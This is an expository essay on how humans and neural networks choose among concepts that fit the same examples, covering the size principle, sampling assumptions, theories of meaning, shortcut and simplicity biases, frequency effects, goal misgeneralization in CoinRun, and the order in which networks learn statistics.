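If examples are random members of a concept, they support some of the concepts that fit them more than others, as the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum showed in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*. The accounts so far treat all concepts that fit as equally well supported. In Tenenbaum's number game, a computer program accepts some of the whole numbers up to 100, and a learner sees a few that it accepts. If these are 16, 8, 2 and 64, most people think of powers of two, although the even numbers fit just as well.

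A random draw from a concept with |h| members produces any particular member with probability 1/|h|. For n independent draws, Bayes' rule gives

p(h | examples) ∝ p(h) × (1/|h|)ⁿ

if the concept h contains all the examples, and zero if it does not. Here p(h) is the prior, the probability the learner gave to h before seeing anything. The factor (1/|h|)ⁿ favours small concepts, and Tenenbaum calls this the size principle.

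There are six powers of two from 2 to 64, and fifty even numbers from 2 to 100. After one example, the size principle favours powers of two by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. After four, it favours them by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. If the program accepted every even number, four random choices would be very unlikely to all be powers of two.

The size principle cannot work without a prior. "Powers of two except 32" has only five members, so after the same four examples the size principle favors it over "powers of two" by (6/5)⁴, or about 2 to 1. Kevin Murphy (2007), in *Bayesian concept learning*, says that the prior has to rule out such unnatural concepts, which brings back Goodman's riddle as the question of which concepts are unnatural. If all 2^100 extensions had equal prior probability, the formula would compare the concepts that fit the examples only by size, and 32 would be no more likely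 than 87 to belong to the concept.

To judge a new number, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the concepts that contain it. This explains why people sometimes seem to follow a rule and sometimes to judge by similarity. Tenenbaum asked eight people to rate how likely 30 test numbers were to belong with the examples. After seeing only 16, they gave fairly even ratings, but slightly higher ones to numbers that resembled 16. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated almost every number near 0 or 1. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit many intervals of similar size, they gave ratings that fell gradually with distance from the examples.

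Tenenbaum's model reproduced all three patterns, and its predictions accounted for 91 percent of the variation in the ratings. The figure was 74 percent for a version without the size principle and 47 percent for a version that always chose the smallest concept, which was too conservative when several concepts were still plausible. However, Tenenbaum supplied the 5,083 candidate concepts himself, modelling them on earlier studies of how people judge the similarity of numbers. He also set two quantities that control the prior. The experiment supports his account of how people choose among familiar concepts, but it does not show how a learner would acquire such concepts in the first place.

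A learner may be able to acquire its prior from earlier problems. In *CURI*, Vedantam, Szlam and colleagues (2021) trained networks on many small concept-learning problems and tested them on new ones, so a network could learn which kinds of concept to expect. In some problems, the examples fitted both a general concept and a more specific one, and a good learner should favour the specific one. The networks of the time had substantial room for improvement.

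### How the examples were chosen

The advantage of 4,800 to 1 depends on how the numbers were chosen. Suppose someone instead picks four numbers at random from 1 to 100, happens to get 16, 8, 2 and 64, and the program accepts all four. The chance of picking those numbers is the same whichever concept the program uses, so the fact that they are all powers of two is not evidence for that concept, and the ratio between "powers of two" and "even numbers" is now 1 to 1.

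The table shows the effect on new numbers when the only candidates are powers of two, even numbers and all numbers up to 100, with equal priors.

| Examples | How they were chosen | Probability that 88 belongs | Probability that 87 belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | At random from the concept | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | At random from the concept | 0.0002 | 0.00001 |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | At random from all numbers, then labelled | 0.67 | 0.33 |

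In the last row, more accepted powers of two would not rule out the concept "even numbers". The learner would need to see the program reject an even number, such as 6.

The same difference appears between two kinds of network training. A system that learns to predict the examples has a lower loss if its concept is narrower. With the loss −log p, spreading probability evenly over the six powers of two gives a loss of 1.8 per example, and spreading it over the fifty even numbers gives 3.9. Over four examples the difference is about 8.5, the logarithm of 4,800. Language models learn this way from text. An image classifier, however, predicts the label from the picture. "Hummingbird" and "hummingbird or feeder" predict the same labels for the training pictures, so they have the same loss. Pictures of feeders under another label would change that, as they seem to have done in the larger version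 of ImageNet.

People may also choose examples because they are typical. Suppose there are 100 kinds of bird, and 20 of them are common garden birds. A learner sees three garden birds and has to work out whether a new word applies to all birds or only to garden birds. If the examples were drawn at random from the birds the word applies to, they favour the narrower meaning by (100/20)³, or 125 to 1. But if the person choosing them would have picked garden birds under either meaning, the examples favour neither. A learner that wrongly assumed random sampling would be far too confident that the word excludes other birds, such as penguins.

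The inference changes again when a helpful teacher chooses the examples. Patrick Shafto and colleagues modelled teaching as choosing the examples that most increase the learner's belief in the right concept. Such a teacher would include a penguin to teach "bird", so if she shows only garden birds, the learner has reason to infer the narrower meaning after all.

There is some evidence that people teach like this. Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (*What Makes a Good Example?*, 2026) showed 24 adults three species of imaginary creature, each varying gradually between two extremes, and asked which creatures they would use to teach the species to someone else. When people could choose only one, they most often chose the creature in the middle, but only 26 percent of the time. When they could choose two or three, they chose creatures much further apart than chance would produce. The rules that best matched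 their choices overall aimed to represent the whole range, sometimes with an added preference for variety, rather than to pick the most typical members. The study measured what people chose, not what anyone learned from it, so it supports only the half of Shafto's account that concerns how teachers choose examples.

A training set of pictures that people happened to take and label can contain mostly typical cases even if nobody selected them for being typical. If the pictures labeled "bird" include no penguins, the label might exclude penguins, or people might just have photographed few of them.

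### Is it a bird, or a bird or a drone?

Suppose engineers train a detector on pictures of birds and of empty sky, and it later responds to drones. Both "bird" and "bird or drone" fitted the training pictures, so the response shows how the detector generalised but not whether it made a mistake. This is the disjunction problem from the first section.

On the simplest causal theory, a state means whatever reliably causes it. The detector's state would then mean "bird or drone", so it would be correct when a drone triggered it. But anything else that reliably triggered it would also become part of its meaning, so it could never be wrong. A better theory has to specify which causes determine what the state means.

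Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that a state's meaning is fixed during the learning period, when a teacher makes sure that the state occurs only when there is a bird. If a drone triggers it later, that is an error. Networks usually have a clearer boundary between training and use than children do, which helps Dretske's proposal. Jerry Fodor objected that what the state indicates depends on what *would* have caused it during training as well as on what did. If a drone would have triggered it then, the state indicated "bird or drone" all along. Engineers can check this for a network by saving copies of its weights during training and showing each copy a drone. If the drone triggers the state in the late copies, Fodor's objection applies. Dretske's later theory gives more weight to why learning made use of the state, which brings it closer to Ruth Millikan's.

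Fodor's own answer is that the state means "bird" because of asymmetric dependence. Drones trigger the state only because birds do, perhaps because the two look alike from below. If birds stopped triggering it, drones would stop too, but if drones stopped, birds could still trigger it.

An experiment might be able to test this in a network, but the result may depend on how the experimenter breaks the connection. If the detector responds to any winged outline against the sky, removing that feature stops both responses, and neither depends on the other. In the hummingbird classifiers, suppressing the shortcut features hardly changed ordinary accuracy, so the response to birds doesn't seem to depend much on the response to feeders. If the response to feeders also survived the removal of every bird feature, there would be no asymmetry, and on Fodor's theory nothing would make "hummingbird" the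 right meaning. It would not help that the network first learned about feeders from pictures that included hummingbirds, because Fodor meant the dependence to hold in the present.

On Millikan's historical account, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises it, a concept refers to the things that made a pattern of behaviour successful enough to persist. This explains well why responding to a drone is a mistake. No drone contributed to the detector's success in training, so drones are not part of what the state is for. The account is less helpful with feeders, as the first section explained, and it does not settle whether the state is for birds or for winged outlines, since the two always occurred together in training.

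Millikan also emphasises the process that later uses a state. In training, only the loss calculation uses the classifier's output. If an airport then used the detector to scare birds off a runway, success would depend on detecting birds, and engineers might keep or replace the detector on that basis. The state's meaning could then come to depend on the detector's job, even if the detector's weights never changed.

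Lewis's view would favour "bird" because it is more natural than "bird or drone", but "winged outline" might be natural enough to compete with it. So the theories differ on what would make the response to drones an error, and none of them explains why the detector generalised to drones. The cause must be its inductive bias, how the engineers sampled the training pictures, or both. Labelled pictures of drones among the "no" examples would have separated the two concepts. Without them, the outcome depended on which features the network's design and training procedure favour, a preference that researchers have measured directly.

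## Which features does training favour when several fit?

When two features both predict the labels in a training set, a network can rely on either or on a mixture. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) explain the outcome by each feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. In the hummingbird photographs, the bird is more predictive than the feeder because most of the pictures have no feeder. But a feeder is often larger than the bird, which may make it more available.

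### Setting the two properties separately

To vary one property without the other, the team generated artificial data. Each example belonged to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1, and had two hidden values, one for a "core" feature and one for a "shortcut". A program drew each value from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at +μ for one class and −μ for the other. The best guess from a single feature is the sign of its value, so its predictivity ρ is

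ρ = Pr(sign of the value = y) = Φ(μ)

where Φ(μ) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below μ. A predictivity of 0.9 needs a μ of 1.28, and 0.85 needs 1.04.

The network never received the two values themselves. Its input x was a list of 100 numbers:

x = α_s · z_s · w_s + α_c · z_c · w_c

Here z_s and z_c are the values of the shortcut and core features, w_s and w_c are random directions in input space, and α_s and α_c are amplifications. Raising α_s makes the shortcut move the input further without changing how well the shortcut predicts the label. The team also varied availability by first passing a feature through the layers of a random network, so that the trained network had more steps to undo.

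They then tested each network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two values, including many where the features pointed to different classes. A reliance score of 1 means that the network's decisions followed only the shortcut, and −1 that they followed only the core feature. Some use of the shortcut is reasonable because it also carries information. With the team's chosen predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9 and correlation between features, the best possible classifier weights the core feature about two and a half times as heavily as the shortcut. The team therefore defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance score minus that of the best classifier.

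When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the best classifier would have weighted them equally, but the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the other feature. One such network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. Using the second method to make a feature harder to recover also made the networks rely more on the other feature.

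The bias depended on the network as well as the data. With the shortcut amplified 64 times as much as the core feature and a predictivity of 0.85, deeper networks were more biased. The fixed function inside each unit also mattered. If that function returns the weighted sum it receives unchanged, the whole network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, however many layers it has. Such linear networks showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. The linear result makes sense because a smaller weight can exactly cancel a larger amplification, so the classifier with the lowest loss is the same whatever the amplification. A nonlinear network can reach many different solutions, and the amplification can influence which one it reaches.

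Hermann and colleagues also derived the direction of the bias for very wide networks with one hidden layer of nonlinear units. Under several simplifying assumptions, such a network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

α₁ · μ₁ > α₂ · μ₂

By this formula, a feature with a predictivity of only 0.6 (a μ of 0.25) overtakes one with a predictivity of 0.9 once its amplification is about five times as large. The inequality doesn't give the strength of the preference, so we can't use it to work out how much amplification a practical network would need before its answers changed.

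In Goodman's example, the more available feature is whichever of green and grue has its own input column. The experiments measure how such differences in availability affect which feature training favours, but they don't make either feature more natural.

### From coloured shapes to photographs

The same pattern appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on pictures of a circle and a square. Each shape's colour gave the value of one feature, and its size set that feature's availability. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the network's bias towards the circle grew as the circle became larger relative to the square. At an availability ratio of 4, the network favoured the circle even when the square predicted the label better.

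Photographs are harder to interpret because nobody can set a background's availability in advance. The team used Waterbirds, a set of images of birds on land or water backgrounds, and kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy fell sharply on images where bird and background disagreed. The best possible classifier would have changed far less. The team concluded that the background was more available than the bird, and tested this by altering the images. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing its colour all improved accuracy on the birds. Networks pretrained on ImageNet responded similarly.

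These results suggest why a network might learn "hummingbird or feeder" from pictures that all contain hummingbirds. They don't give a general way to predict shortcuts, because researchers have to infer a feature's availability in photographs from what the network does. They can measure size and colour, but they don't yet have a complete list of the properties that make a feature easy for a network to extract.

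### Texture and shape

The best-known preference of this kind is for texture over shape, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2018 in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They made pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People almost always named the shape, while a standard ImageNet classifier usually named the texture. When the team retrained the network on pictures whose original textures they had replaced with those of paintings, it mostly named the shape, so its design did not force it to use texture.

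Later work changed both the estimated size of the effect and its interpretation, so it is no longer safe to say simply that networks see texture and people see shape. Hermann, Ting Chen and Simon Kornblith found in 2020 that part of the preference for texture came from the way engineers crop and alter training pictures. In 2023, Google's very large vision model ViT-22B named the shape in 87 percent of its shape-or-texture decisions, not far from the human figure of 96 percent. Tom Burgert and colleagues questioned the original test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They removed one kind of cue at a time instead of making two conflict, and found that these networks depended mainly on local shape. The findings don't strictly contradict each other, because a test with conflicting cues shows which one a network favours, while a test that removes cues shows how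 well it does without each.

### Learned equally well, represented unequally

In all these experiments, networks could use different features to predict the same label. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, instead trained networks to report each feature through its own output, so a network could not rely on one feature and ignore the others. In the simplest version, the input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one number in the list, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other numbers was odd. A small network learned both perfectly, including on lists it had not seen.

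The team then measured how much of the activity just before the output each feature accounted for:

share = 1 − (average squared error in predicting the activity from the feature) / (average squared distance of the activity from its mean)

A follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), found that the easy feature had a share of over 50 percent and the hard one about 5 percent. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was improving.

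Part of the gap came from the order of learning. Networks usually learn easy features first, and whatever they learn first tends to take up more of the representation. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. In a simpler case, to compute whether exactly one of two inputs, X and Y, is 1, a network can check that at least one is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check separately for "X without Y" and "Y without X" and combine the results. The two methods produce different activity, and a measure of only the final answer misses the intermediate steps. When the team counted all activity related to the hard feature's four inputs and also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared.

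This can mislead anyone inspecting a network to see what it has learned. A common method is to keep only the principal components, the directions along which the activity varies most. With the top two, the team could recover the easy feature perfectly, but they did no better than chance on the hard feature until they kept at least four. A plot of the top two would therefore suggest that the network tracks only the easy feature. Comparisons between networks can mislead in a similar way, because a network trained on both features looks much like one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that sparse autoencoders may have this weakness too, because their training rewards them for reproducing the largest variations in activity.

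The network still used the weaker representation. When the team shifted the activity along the hard feature's direction, the network's answers about that feature flipped, while its answers about the easy one stayed the same unless the shift was extremely large. Flipping the answers about the hard feature also took a smaller shift than flipping those about the easy one. This follows because variance grows with the square of distance, so a tenfold difference in share of variance corresponds to a shift only about a third as long.

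The imbalance can also affect later training. The team trained new classifiers on the finished representations, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one. The imbalance had made no difference to the first task, but it made the easy feature more available for the next. Fine-tuning also starts from representations shaped in this way by earlier training.

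The direction of the imbalance varies more than these examples suggest. In pictures of single objects, image networks without shortcut connections between layers represented colour, the easiest feature to learn, most strongly. ResNets, which have such connections, also learned colour first but represented shape most strongly. With three objects in the picture and different questions, ResNets favoured colour and texture over shape. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, slightly favoured the hard feature when combined with one common training algorithm. A strong representation is some evidence that a feature was easy or was learned early, but it is not a reliable measure of the feature's importance.

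### Are concepts with short descriptions easier?

So far, "easy" has meant easy for a particular network. A more general proposal is that a concept is easy if it has a short description. Jacob Feldman found in 2000 that people have more trouble learning categories that take longer logical formulas to describe. Networks may not find the same categories hard, since they don't learn by shortening logical formulas.

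Carcassi and Szymanik (2022), in *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, trained 25 small networks on each of the 65,536 categories that four yes-or-no properties can define. They measured how hard each category was to learn by the average loss over the whole of training, and compared this with the length of the shortest logical formula for the category. The networks generally learned categories with shorter formulas faster.

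The comparison depends on which operators the formulas may use. "Exactly one of p and q" needs only one operator if the language has a word for it. Without that word, the formula becomes "(p or q) and not (p and q)". Carcassi and Szymanik repeated the comparison for 358 sets of operators that gave different formula lengths. The correlation was positive overall but varied a good deal, and it was weaker for languages with an operator for "exactly one of". Such an operator shortens the descriptions of some categories that are still hard for networks to learn, including odd-or-even categories of the kind Lampinen and colleagues used. As in Goodman's problem, which description is shortest depends on the choice of language, but how hard the categories are for a network to learn gives a way to compare languages.

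Large language models show a similar pattern during in-context learning, when they learn from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights. In *Complexity of In-Context Concept Learning in Language Models*, Wang (2025) invented the word "bnik" and gave models statements such as "There are 15 apples. Alice has 10 of the apples", followed by whether Alice has bnik of the apples. After 10 positive and 10 negative examples, the models judged a new case.

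Wang measured a concept's complexity by the number of operators in its shortest definition. "Less than 5" has one, and "between 5 and 10" has three: two comparisons and an "and". Average accuracy fell from 83 percent at the simplest of five levels to 66 percent at the most complex for Google's Gemma 2 9B, and from 90 to 74 percent for Alibaba's Qwen2-72B. Guessing would give 50 percent. Accuracy also declined for two other models. The correlations between complexity and average accuracy were strong, from −0.85 to −0.96, but each was calculated from only five averages, and the one for Qwen2-72B narrowly missed statistical significance. Wang also used only one wording for the prompts, and all four models date from 2024.

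Description length does not explain one difference. In Wang's language, "more than half" and "less than half" are equally complex, but a model called K2-65B learned "more than" concepts more accurately on average. The difference appeared at all five training stages Wang examined and tended to be larger at the earlier ones. People also take longer over "less than" and make more mistakes with it. One explanation is that "less than" contains a hidden negation, roughly "not more than". If the language had no symbol for "less than", descriptions of "less than" concepts would be longer, but changing the language after the result is known gives only weak support for the description-length rule. Alternatively, something other than length may matter, such as how often each expression appeared in the model's training text, which Wang did not test.

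### When a prompt fits two rules

When two concepts fit the same examples, a learner won't necessarily choose the one that is easier to learn. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) tested this choice in *In-Context Occam's Razor* by giving GPT-4 labelled strings of five to seven zeros and ones. One possible rule for the labels was to copy the first digit, and the other was to take the majority of three chosen digits. In some prompts, both rules gave the right label for every example, and they gave different labels only for the final string.

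When the examples fitted both rules, GPT-4 followed the simpler one. When they fitted only the majority rule, its answers agreed more with that rule, so it could use the rule to some extent. However, the simpler rule always concerned the first digit, so GPT-4's choice may reflect a preference for whatever comes first rather than for short rules. The test also used only 50 prompts for each condition.

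The team also trained small transformers, which they could control more closely, to predict the next symbol in random sequences. In simple sequences, the probability of each symbol depended on the one before it, and in complex ones it depended on the previous three. Simple sequences fit both the simple rule and the complex one, because a rule that uses three symbols can give the earlier two no influence. Transformers trained on both kinds of sequence used the simple rule for new simple sequences and the complex rule for complex ones. Similarly, in numerical prediction, when the examples fitted both a solution that used all the input numbers and one that used only half, the transformers' answers were closer to the one that used half.

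An ideal learner would behave this way for the reason behind the size principle, since a flexible rule spreads its probability over more possible sequences. For a long sequence, the logarithm of the probability that a kind of rule gives to it is roughly

log p(sequence | s) ≈ fit − ½ · V^s · (V − 1) · log T

where s is the number of previous symbols the rule uses, V is the number of different symbols, T is the length of the sequence, and "fit" is how well the best rule of that kind predicts the sequence. The second term is a penalty that grows with the number of probabilities the rule has to specify. For three symbols and a sequence of 300, the penalty is about 17 when s is 1 and 154 when s is 3. The complex rule will always fit a little better, because it can match chance patterns, but on a simple sequence it won't gain anything like 137.

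The transformer learned this preference from its training data. When Deora and colleagues trained one only on complex sequences, it used the longer history even for simple ones. It favoured a simple explanation of a new sequence only if its training had included simple sequences. In Bayesian terms, its prior came from its training distribution. A language model's preference for simple rules could have a similar origin, since its training text contains a great many simple regularities. Carcassi and Szymanik, by contrast, measured a preference for simplicity in networks that began with random weights, where no earlier training could have supplied it. The evidence suggests that the preference can come both from how gradient descent changes a new network's weights and from the tasks a model has already been trained on.

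### How often a concept appears

Even a simple concept needs enough examples. Training lowers the average loss, so each kind of case counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose a network could learn to raise the probability it gives the right label for a rare concept from 0.01 to 0.9. Its loss on each example of the concept would fall from about 4.6 to 0.1. But if the concept occurs in one example out of 100,000, the average loss would fall by only 0.000045. Features that help with common cases reduce the average loss far more, and training may end before the network has learned the rare concept at all.

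A feature's frequency can affect how a network represents it without affecting accuracy. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on pairs of equally difficult features, one present in half the examples and the other in a tenth. The networks learned all the features perfectly, but the rarer ones accounted for less of the variance in the networks' activity. The researchers attribute this to frequent features producing more updates to the weights, so that the network learns them earlier. Some of the difference may be arithmetic, because a feature present in a tenth of cases adds only about a third as much variance as one present in half, even if both shift the activity equally far.

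Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of frequency on a much larger scale in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They studied models that train on pictures with captions, such as CLIP, and models that generate pictures from text. CLIP can sort photographs into classes it was never specifically trained to recognise, by checking which class name best matches each picture. This is called zero-shot classification. The team estimated how often about 4,000 concepts occurred in five training collections, and compared this with the performance of 34 models. The relation was close to

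accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of examples)

where a and b are constants. Each tenfold increase in examples adds the same amount, b, to the accuracy. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples adds ten points, the next ten points take another 9,000 examples, and the ten after that take 90,000. Linear gains in accuracy therefore needed exponentially more examples, and the models did poorly on a new test made of rare concepts.

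The comparison is between different concepts, so it doesn't prove that frequency alone causes the difference. Common things might also be easier to recognise or have clearer names. The team found the same trend after allowing for how similar the test pictures were to the training pictures, so that similarity doesn't explain the trend, but other explanations remain possible.

Later studies have supported this relation but also found limits to it. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on combinations of objects that never occurred together in its training data, and could predict its performance from how often the separate objects had appeared. A model may therefore need many examples of each object but few or none of a particular pair. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training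 Data?*, Xin Wen and colleagues (2024) found that unequal frequencies harmed CLIP less than they harmed classifiers trained on a fixed list of labels. One reason is that CLIP matches each picture against only the captions in the same small batch, which don't always include the most common classes. The number of examples a concept needs therefore depends on the training task, so the formula's constants for one kind of model should not be used for another.

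### The coin at the end of the level

How often training includes examples that separate two concepts also affects which one a system learns. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes a program trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. It played CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the program still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

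"Get the coin" and "go to the end" had earned the same rewards in training, so they were equally predictive. Going right was probably more available, because it works without finding the coin on the screen. Langosco and colleagues also trained programs on mixtures in which some levels had the coin in a random place. Programs trained with more of these levels ignored the coin less often.

Later researchers have tried to get the intended behaviour when such levels are missing or rare. In 2023, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues reported a method that solved the CoinRun problem without reward information from the changed levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the training procedure search for levels where the program fell furthest short of the best possible score. If a few levels separate the two goals, a program that has learned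 the wrong one does badly on them, so the procedure selects them more often. In simple maze-like games, this worked better than drawing levels at random, though it did not always produce the intended behaviour.

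## When are typical cases and exceptions learned?

In most cases researchers have studied, a network first learns broad distinctions that many training examples share, and only later the details that hold for a few. The order matters because engineers may stop training before the network has learned the details, and because early learning can make later learning harder. The clearest explanation of this order comes from networks simple enough to analyse exactly.

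### Broad distinctions first

Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli studied deep linear networks in a 2019 paper on how children and networks learn about kinds of things. Extra layers don't let a linear network compute anything new, but they change how it learns, because the weights in different layers multiply one another.

The smallest example has one weight in each of two layers, u and v. For an input of 1, the output is a = u · v. If the right output is s and the loss is half the squared error, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other one:

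τ · du/dt = v · (s − a)

τ · dv/dt = u · (s − a)

Here τ is a time constant that depends on the step size. If the two weights start equal, then a = u², and the equations combine into

τ · da/dt = 2a · (s − a)

While a is close to zero, it hardly changes, because each weight is small and so the correction to the other is small too. Learning then speeds up, and slows again as a approaches s. The result is an S-shaped curve, where a₀ is the starting value of a:

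a(t) = s / [1 + (s/a₀ − 1) · e^(−2st/τ)]

The network has learned half of s at the time

t = (τ / 2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1)

The logarithm changes slowly, so this time is roughly proportional to 1/s. With τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.01, a reaches half of s at about t = 0.75 when s = 4, and at about t = 2.3 when s = 1. A single-layer network would instead follow τ · da/dt = s − a, and reach half of s at about t = 0.7 for either value. So the advantage of strong patterns comes from having more than one layer.

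In a larger network, s is the strength of a pattern in which certain inputs and outputs vary together. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds these patterns and their strengths. If the weights start small and the inputs are uncorrelated, the network learns each pattern almost independently, along its own S-shaped curve.

Suppose a network learns the properties of five animals and five plants. The animals share three properties, such as being able to move, and each has one property of its own, such as the canary's yellow color or the robin's red breast. The plants are arranged in the same way, with different properties. The pattern that links the animals as a group to their properties has a strength of √(5 × 3 + 1) = 4, and so does the corresponding pattern for plants. The pattern that separates the canary from the robin has a strength of 1. The table uses the same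 starting value and time constant as before.

| Time | Animal pattern learned | Canary versus robin learned | Output for "yellow", given canary | Output for "yellow", given robin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 50% | 4% | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 1.2 | 97% | 10% | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 2.3 | 100% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 4.0 | 100% | 97% | 0.97 | 0.01 |

At time 1.2 the network separates animals from plants almost perfectly, but it gives nearly the same answers for the canary and the robin. Both sets are close to the answers for an average animal, which has all the shared properties and one fifth of each individual property. The output for a yellow robin also rises for a while before it falls, although no training example showed a yellow robin. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli compared temporary errors like this to children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones.

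The animal pattern is strong because many examples and several properties support it. If five more animals shared the same three properties, the pattern's strength would rise to about 5.6, and the network would learn it sooner. If the canary and the robin each had many properties of their own, the network would learn to tell them apart much sooner than in the table.

### Averages before finer statistics

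No formula like this covers a deep nonlinear network trained on photographs, but we can still ask what information about the pictures the network uses at each stage of training. The simplest information is an average, such as the usual brightness of each pixel in pictures of ships. Covariances are the next simplest, and record how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at once.

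Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, began with a single artificial neuron that had to separate two classes. Early in training, its weights pointed in the direction

w ∝ m₊ − m₋

where m₊ and m₋ are the average inputs of the classes. For classes of equal size, this amounts to choosing the class whose average is closer, which is the simplest form of the prototype rule. Later the weights moved towards

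w ∝ C⁻¹ (m₊ − m₋)

where C is the covariance within the classes. This version gives less weight to directions in which members of the same class vary a lot anyway. Finally, higher-order statistics moved the weights towards the perfect solution. The boundary between the classes was a straight line all along, so the neuron's rule did not become more complex. It only came to depend on more of the information in the data.

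To test larger networks, the team made artificial copies of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The simplest copy kept each class's averages and covariances but was otherwise random. Two others came from image-generating networks and kept more of the higher-order statistics. The team trained the same 18-layer network separately on each copy and on the real photographs, and tested every trained version on real photographs.

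For about the first 50 training steps, the network trained on the crudest copy did as well as the one trained on real photographs. Networks trained on the better copies matched it for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. In each case, the extra information in the real photographs did not improve accuracy until after that point. Several other designs, including a vision transformer, learned in the same order. A network already trained on ImageNet did too, though faster, so the order does not depend on starting from random weights.

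In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the test by training networks on real pictures and testing them on altered ones. This gives more direct evidence about ordinary training. In one test, they adjusted pictures of one class until their averages and covariances matched those of another. An airplane might become slightly greener but still look like an airplane. A network that relied mainly on these simple statistics would put the altered picture in the second class.

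Early in training, networks often assigned the altered pictures to the second class. With ten classes, one type of network did so for over 40 percent of them after about 1,000 of its 65,000 training steps. A network that ignored the change would have chosen the second class far less than 10 percent of the time. In another test, the team kept the simple statistics and made everything else as random as possible. Accuracy peaked first on pictures that kept only the distribution of each pixel's values, then peaked later and higher on pictures that also kept the covariances. On some datasets, networks early in training did better on the random pictures than on real ones. By the end, their accuracy on the random pictures had fallen, often below chance. Network size made surprisingly little difference.

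### Words and generated pictures

The simplest statistic of a text is how often each token occurs, and the next simplest is how often each pair of consecutive tokens occurs. Belrose and colleagues proved that these frequencies correspond exactly to the averages and higher-order statistics of a numerical encoding of the text. They then tested Pythia, a family of language models with public copies from many points in training, on artificial text that matched ordinary text only in these frequencies.

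Within the first few hundred steps, the models' loss reached a minimum on text with the right single-token frequencies, then a lower minimum on text with the right pair frequencies. Both losses then rose until about step 1,000, as the models came to predict more structure than the artificial text had, but later fell again. The team attributes the later fall to in-context learning, since the largest model's predictions by then improved over the course of each artificial passage. A model that has stopped relying on a simple statistic during training may still be able to learn it again from a prompt.

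In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) studied interactions among larger numbers of words. Words interact when the effect of one depends on another. In a book review, for example, "good" makes "recommend" more likely, but less so if "not" comes before "good". They trained a transformer to fill in missing words in Wikipedia articles, then tested it on artificial copies that limited how many words could interact. For about 20 passes through the training data, its losses on the different copies were similar. After about 60 passes, its loss had stopped improving on the copies with only interactions among a few words, but was still improving on the copy with interactions among many words.

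Diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, learn in the same order. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained one on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures. For about the first 1,000 training steps, it removed noise equally well from real pictures and from random ones with the same averages and covariances. After that, it did better on the real pictures.

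Bardone and colleagues also proved that a simplified model whose inputs contain d numbers needs a number of examples roughly proportional to d to learn a pattern in pairs of numbers, but at least d³ to learn one that appears only when four numbers are considered together. If d is 100, that is 100 examples versus a million, ignoring constant factors. But if the two patterns have correlated causes, the model can learn the harder one from a number of examples proportional to d. Models might therefore learn a subtle regularity early if it is closely tied to an obvious one.

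### Simple or frequent?

Researchers usually take these results to show that networks prefer simple patterns. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) suggest another possibility in *Position*, a paper that calls for more study of how training produces behaviour. Networks may instead favour patterns that occur often, and simple patterns may be common because of nature or the way people collect data. They offer this as an open question and do not test it.

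The two explanations are hard to separate because simple patterns are often frequent too. For example, a word must occur at least as often as any word pair containing it. In the deep linear network, a pattern's strength depends on how many examples share it, so simplicity isn't a separate cause in the theory.

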